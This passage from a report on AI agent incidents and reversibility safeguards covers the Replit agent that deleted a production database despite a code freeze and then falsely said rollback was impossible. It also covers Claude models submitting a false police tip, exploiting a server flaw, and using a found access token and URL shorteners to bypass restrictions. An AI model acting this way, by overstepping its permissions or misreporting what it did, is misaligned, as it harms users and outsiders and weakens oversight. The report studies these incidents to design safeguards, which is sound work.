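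| Model judge | Forbidden changes and false claims of success | Correct work, if its instructions make it too strict |

These types overlap. Im's commitment check is a very simple step check, while Gaia2's checker, which compares every change with a reference, also catches wrong content. OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints work like a rubric scored mostly by programs. If each of 27 checkpoints independently rejects 1% of correct work, about 24% of fully correct attempts will miss a full score.

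In the archive job, a model judge would probably overlook the lost lines, since tar reported no error and the agent said it had finished. A step check would catch the mistake if its author had listed sync.log as a file to keep. A rubric could include "no data was lost", but whoever applied it would need to know what the background program had written after tar read the log.

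## Records from real use: damage, detection and undo

Benchmarks check the result of every attempt, but when an agent works on a company's own systems, people discover damage only if they look for it or need something that is now missing. Reports from real use are therefore patchy, but they cover how long a mistake went unnoticed, who it affected and whether anyone could reverse it, which benchmark scores leave out.

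### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The application, the database and the agent all ran on Replit.

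Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. When he returned to the project, he found the agent had deleted the data. According to Dhaka Stream, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

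Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's explanation. In the messages that SFist (2025) quotes, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first. These messages are weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A model explaining an earlier action writes new text that fits the conversation, and "panicked" is what a person might write after such a mistake. The trajectory up to the deletion would be much better evidence of what the agent had observed and what it took to be true.

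Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation. He said an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Programmers try out changes in a development database, while the production database holds the data people depend on. The agent could reach the production data while doing development work. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so nothing outside the model stopped the command.

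The agent then also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, would not work. The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described the feature. He got the data back anyway. Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery, while Vanlightly writes in a blog post that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback. Masad wrote that Replit keeps backups and can restore a whole project with one click.

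The false message could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had given up on the data. In the formal models, an error is either permanent or repairable, but in practice a repairable error can become permanent if nobody knows that a repair exists, and an agent's own statement is a poor guide to whether one does.

Replit announced that it would separate development from production databases automatically, improve rollbacks, and add a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation matters most because it works even when the agent disregards an instruction and the user isn't watching.

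Vanlightly mentions a similar case from a few days later, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. A hosted service can keep backups without its users having to set them up, but a folder on someone's own computer is backed up only if somebody has arranged it.

### A test that reached the police

An agent can also affect outsiders while its developer is only testing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several such cases.

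Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes details of an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The instructions prohibited the agent from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

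On July 18, the agent opened a page about an unsolved homicide on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. It wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, though the site contained no description of the killer. The agent left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Judged only by its task, the agent did well, because it found a plausible use for the page and carried it out. Anthropic thinks it was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. The agent's few untrue sentences went into the records of a police website, whereas they would have stayed in a file if the researchers had asked the model only to write an example tip.

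The site marked the agent's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found it there only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators but also made it less likely that anyone would notice what the agent had done.

Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, after 72 days, and informed the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the submission; the technical review and notification took only about ten days. Faster reporting rules would have saved far less time than a check that detected the form on the day the agent sent it.

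In other cases, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token (a string that a server accepts as proof of permission) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

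Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given. Persistence is useful when a command fails because of a temporary fault. It becomes a problem when the obstacle is deliberate, and an error message may look much the same in both cases. The DynaWeave paper's distinction applies here. The researcher still wanted the statistics, so the agent could reasonably change its plan, but the new plan could not include data that the agency charged for. The fact that the token worked did not give the agent permission to use it.

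According to Anthropic, these cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It notified the government agencies involved but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the cases were. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and argued it showed the need for independent verification.

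Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in staff tests. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, because the company already knew about them and new cases may look different.

Offline copies of websites leave out some of the difficulties of public ones. But nobody watches every run of an automated test on randomly selected live pages, as someone did in the SeeAct study, and the test's developers can't list every kind of form in advance.

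### How often agents cause damage

The founder's deleted database and the invented murder tip don't show how common such events are. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times the event could have happened, and incident reports usually don't include that number. Both cases also made the news, whereas an agent that overwrites one spreadsheet cell may go unnoticed. Incident reports can therefore exaggerate the share of dramatic failures and miss most of the small ones.

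Some figures do have denominators, but the denominators are so different that the rates can't be compared directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

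*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two more figures. One comes from a test of destructive behaviour in which the testers supplied the beginning of the model's response. The other is how often automatic monitoring found the model getting around a restriction.

| Source of the figure | Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
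| Security test, Claude Mythos 5 | 21% | 43 runs with internet access and without the usual safeguards |
| Destructive-action test, Claude Mythos Preview | 18% to 25% | Test cases with a supplied beginning |
| Monitoring of restrictions, Claude Mythos Preview | Below 0.01% | All completions |
| Search for serious incidents, several Claude models | About 1 in 120 million | All transcripts searched |

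The testers created situations in which the model could easily do harm, so the first two rates are high and don't predict what happens in an ordinary office. They are still useful for comparing models. In the destructive-action test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 40% to 48%, about twice that of Mythos Preview.

The last rate is too low to represent real use. In many of the 481 million transcripts, the agent had no chance to reach an outside system, and a first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. The search also covered only incidents of a certain severity, and Anthropic reported the milder ones, including the false tip, a month later.

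Monitoring comes closest to a usable rate, but it measures the rate per completion, and a session can contain many completions. Anthropic separately found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and that each user prompt leads to around ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. If each action takes one completion, a session has about 40. A rate of 0.01% per completion would then affect up to one session in 250, assuming that no session contains more than one such event. The true rate may be much lower because 0.01% is an upper limit, and the two sets of data may cover different models and kinds of work. Monitoring also counts only the events it detects.

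In the same usage data, users make about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic describes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The figures don't measure how many of these decisions are wrong, but they suggest that a user will often learn about a bad command only from its effects, so being able to reverse those effects matters a great deal.

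### Copies, snapshots, trial runs and transactions

The safest way to keep an agent's changes reversible is to have it work on an isolated copy. A person or program then transfers the good changes to the original. Replit's separate development database works on this principle.

Transferring the changes is easy if the original has stayed the same, but the shared office folder may have changed in the meantime. The scaffold then has to compare three versions of each file: the one it copied at the start, the agent's version and the current original. If only the agent changed a file, the scaffold can transfer the change. If the original has changed too, as sync.log would have after the background program wrote two hundred new lines, the scaffold should leave that file alone and report a conflict.

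A snapshot preserves an earlier state of the files while the agent works on the originals. Many file systems can take one almost instantly because they only record which disk blocks hold the current data, rather than copying it. They write later changes to other blocks and can restore a file by going back to the old ones. The snapshot has to be kept where the agent can't delete it.

Restoring everything also removes other people's work. Suppose the scaffold takes a snapshot at 10:00, the agent deletes a spreadsheet at 10:20, and a colleague enters new figures in another file at 10:40. A full restore at 11:00 brings back the spreadsheet but erases the figures. Restoring only the spreadsheet avoids this, but somebody has to know which files the agent damaged.

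Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes a broad restore that discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, changes to the database and the conversation with the agent. Losing the conversation could help, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their history is full of earlier errors. But it also removes the record of what went wrong, so the agent may repeat the mistake. A short note stored outside the project would preserve the lesson without the failed attempts.

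A snapshot can't restore data that didn't exist when the system took it. In the archive job, a snapshot from just before tar started would contain the old sync.log but not the two hundred lines that arrived afterwards. A holding folder is better for this mistake because the log keeps all its lines if the agent moves it there instead of deleting it. On Linux, a program that already has the file open will continue writing to it after the move, as long as the file stays on the same file system. This kind of change raised the success rate in the formal models, though that result came from arithmetic, not an experiment.

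A trial run shows what a command would do without doing it. For the archive job, it would list the sixty-one files the command is about to delete. This helps only if the reader knows that one of them doesn't belong there. The list can also go out of date before the real command runs, so a well-designed scaffold would save each file's size and modification time, then skip any file that no longer matches.

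Databases offer transactions, which combine several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent moves a meeting to another room, it has to release one room and reserve the other. Inside a transaction, it can cancel both changes until it commits them (makes them final). After that, it can only try to undo the move with new changes, and somebody else may have taken the old room by then.

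Transactions are awkward for agents because agents are slow. Some databases lock the records in a transaction, so colleagues would have to wait while the model reasons. It is better for the agent to decide on all the changes first. The scaffold can then open a transaction, check that the relevant records are still the same, and apply the changes in a fraction of a second.

These four methods work well inside a system that one organisation controls, but they can't take back something that has left it.

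| Method | A spreadsheet the agent deletes | A booking it changes in a database | An email it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | The original is still there | The original is still there | Goes out if the copy has access to real email |
| Snapshot | Comes back without later edits | Comes back if the snapshot includes the database | Can't be recalled |
| Trial run | Survives if someone spots the mistake in the list | Survives if someone spots the mistake in the preview | Can't be recalled after the real run |
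| Transaction | Usually no help, since ordinary file commands take effect at once | Can be cancelled until the agent commits | Can't be recalled |

The false police tip belongs in the last column. Even if Anthropic had deleted the machine that ran the test, the tip would still have been in the site's records. Deleting the machine also would not undo a payment to another company or a password posted in public. A later refund or a new password limits the harm, but other people may already have acted on what they received. An agent can also leak something without noticing. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a key with its finished code.

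For email, the scaffold can hold messages in an outgoing queue and send them only after the rest of the job has passed its checks. This gives people time to catch a mistake, but it doesn't help when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

### Permissions and approval

Limited permissions stop an action before it has any effect. If the agent's account can read the shared folder but not delete from it, the operating system refuses any delete command the agent issues. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, and only in the situations its author thought of. Lemkin's code freeze failed because the model didn't follow it, and the list of forbidden actions in the police case failed because it didn't cover the situation that arose.

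A browser that blocked form submissions except on approved sites would have stopped the false tip. It would also have blocked some searches and other harmless uses of forms, so developers have to weigh safety against usefulness. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes in allowed actions or make those mistakes reversible. For example, an agent allowed to send tips can send a false one, and an agent allowed to edit a spreadsheet can enter the wrong number.

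The access token on the state agency's dashboard shows that limits on the agent's own account don't help if it finds someone else's credentials and an outside server accepts them. The scaffold also has to restrict which servers the agent can contact and which credentials it can send them.

Where permissions are too coarse, the scaffold can pause before certain actions and ask a person to approve them. Anthropic's browser agent did this for high-risk actions such as publishing, buying and sharing personal data. Willison (2025, *26th August 2025*) found Anthropic's approach unusually open about the dangers but still expected it to fail, because he thought ordinary users couldn't reasonably be expected to make good decisions about these security risks.

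A related objection is that people will approve requests without reading them, which the usage data make plausible. Someone who had to approve every action in a typical Claude Code session would face about 40 requests, and Claude writes an average of about 2,400 words per turn, or almost 10,000 over four turns. Few people would read all of that carefully. But these figures only measure the amount of work involved, not how often users actually approve requests unread.

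The Replit case supports Willison's point about judgment. Lemkin ran a community for software companies, had used the product for nine days and was paying close attention after the data was lost. Yet he seems to have believed a false message about whether he could recover the data. A request that relies on the agent's own description of an action is therefore risky, even if the user reads every word.

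Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse would probably help. If one action in 20 were hard to reverse, a typical session would need two approvals instead of 40. The scaffold should identify these actions, since an agent that misjudges a command may also misjudge whether to ask about it. The scaffold should also show the user the actual change, such as the list of files or the text and recipient of an email, instead of the agent's summary.

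Approvals can also go out of date, for example if a ticket's price rises before the agent buys it. The scaffold can catch this by storing the approved price and asking for approval again if the price has changed.

For the archive job, an office could let the agent move old files to a holding folder but not delete anything. A month later, a person would review the list and empty the folder. The agent could work without interruptions, and anyone who found sync.log missing during that month could put it back with all its lines. The office would have to wait a month for its disk space or keep the holding folder on another disk. Moving a log to another disk while a program has it open would again risk losing its newest lines.
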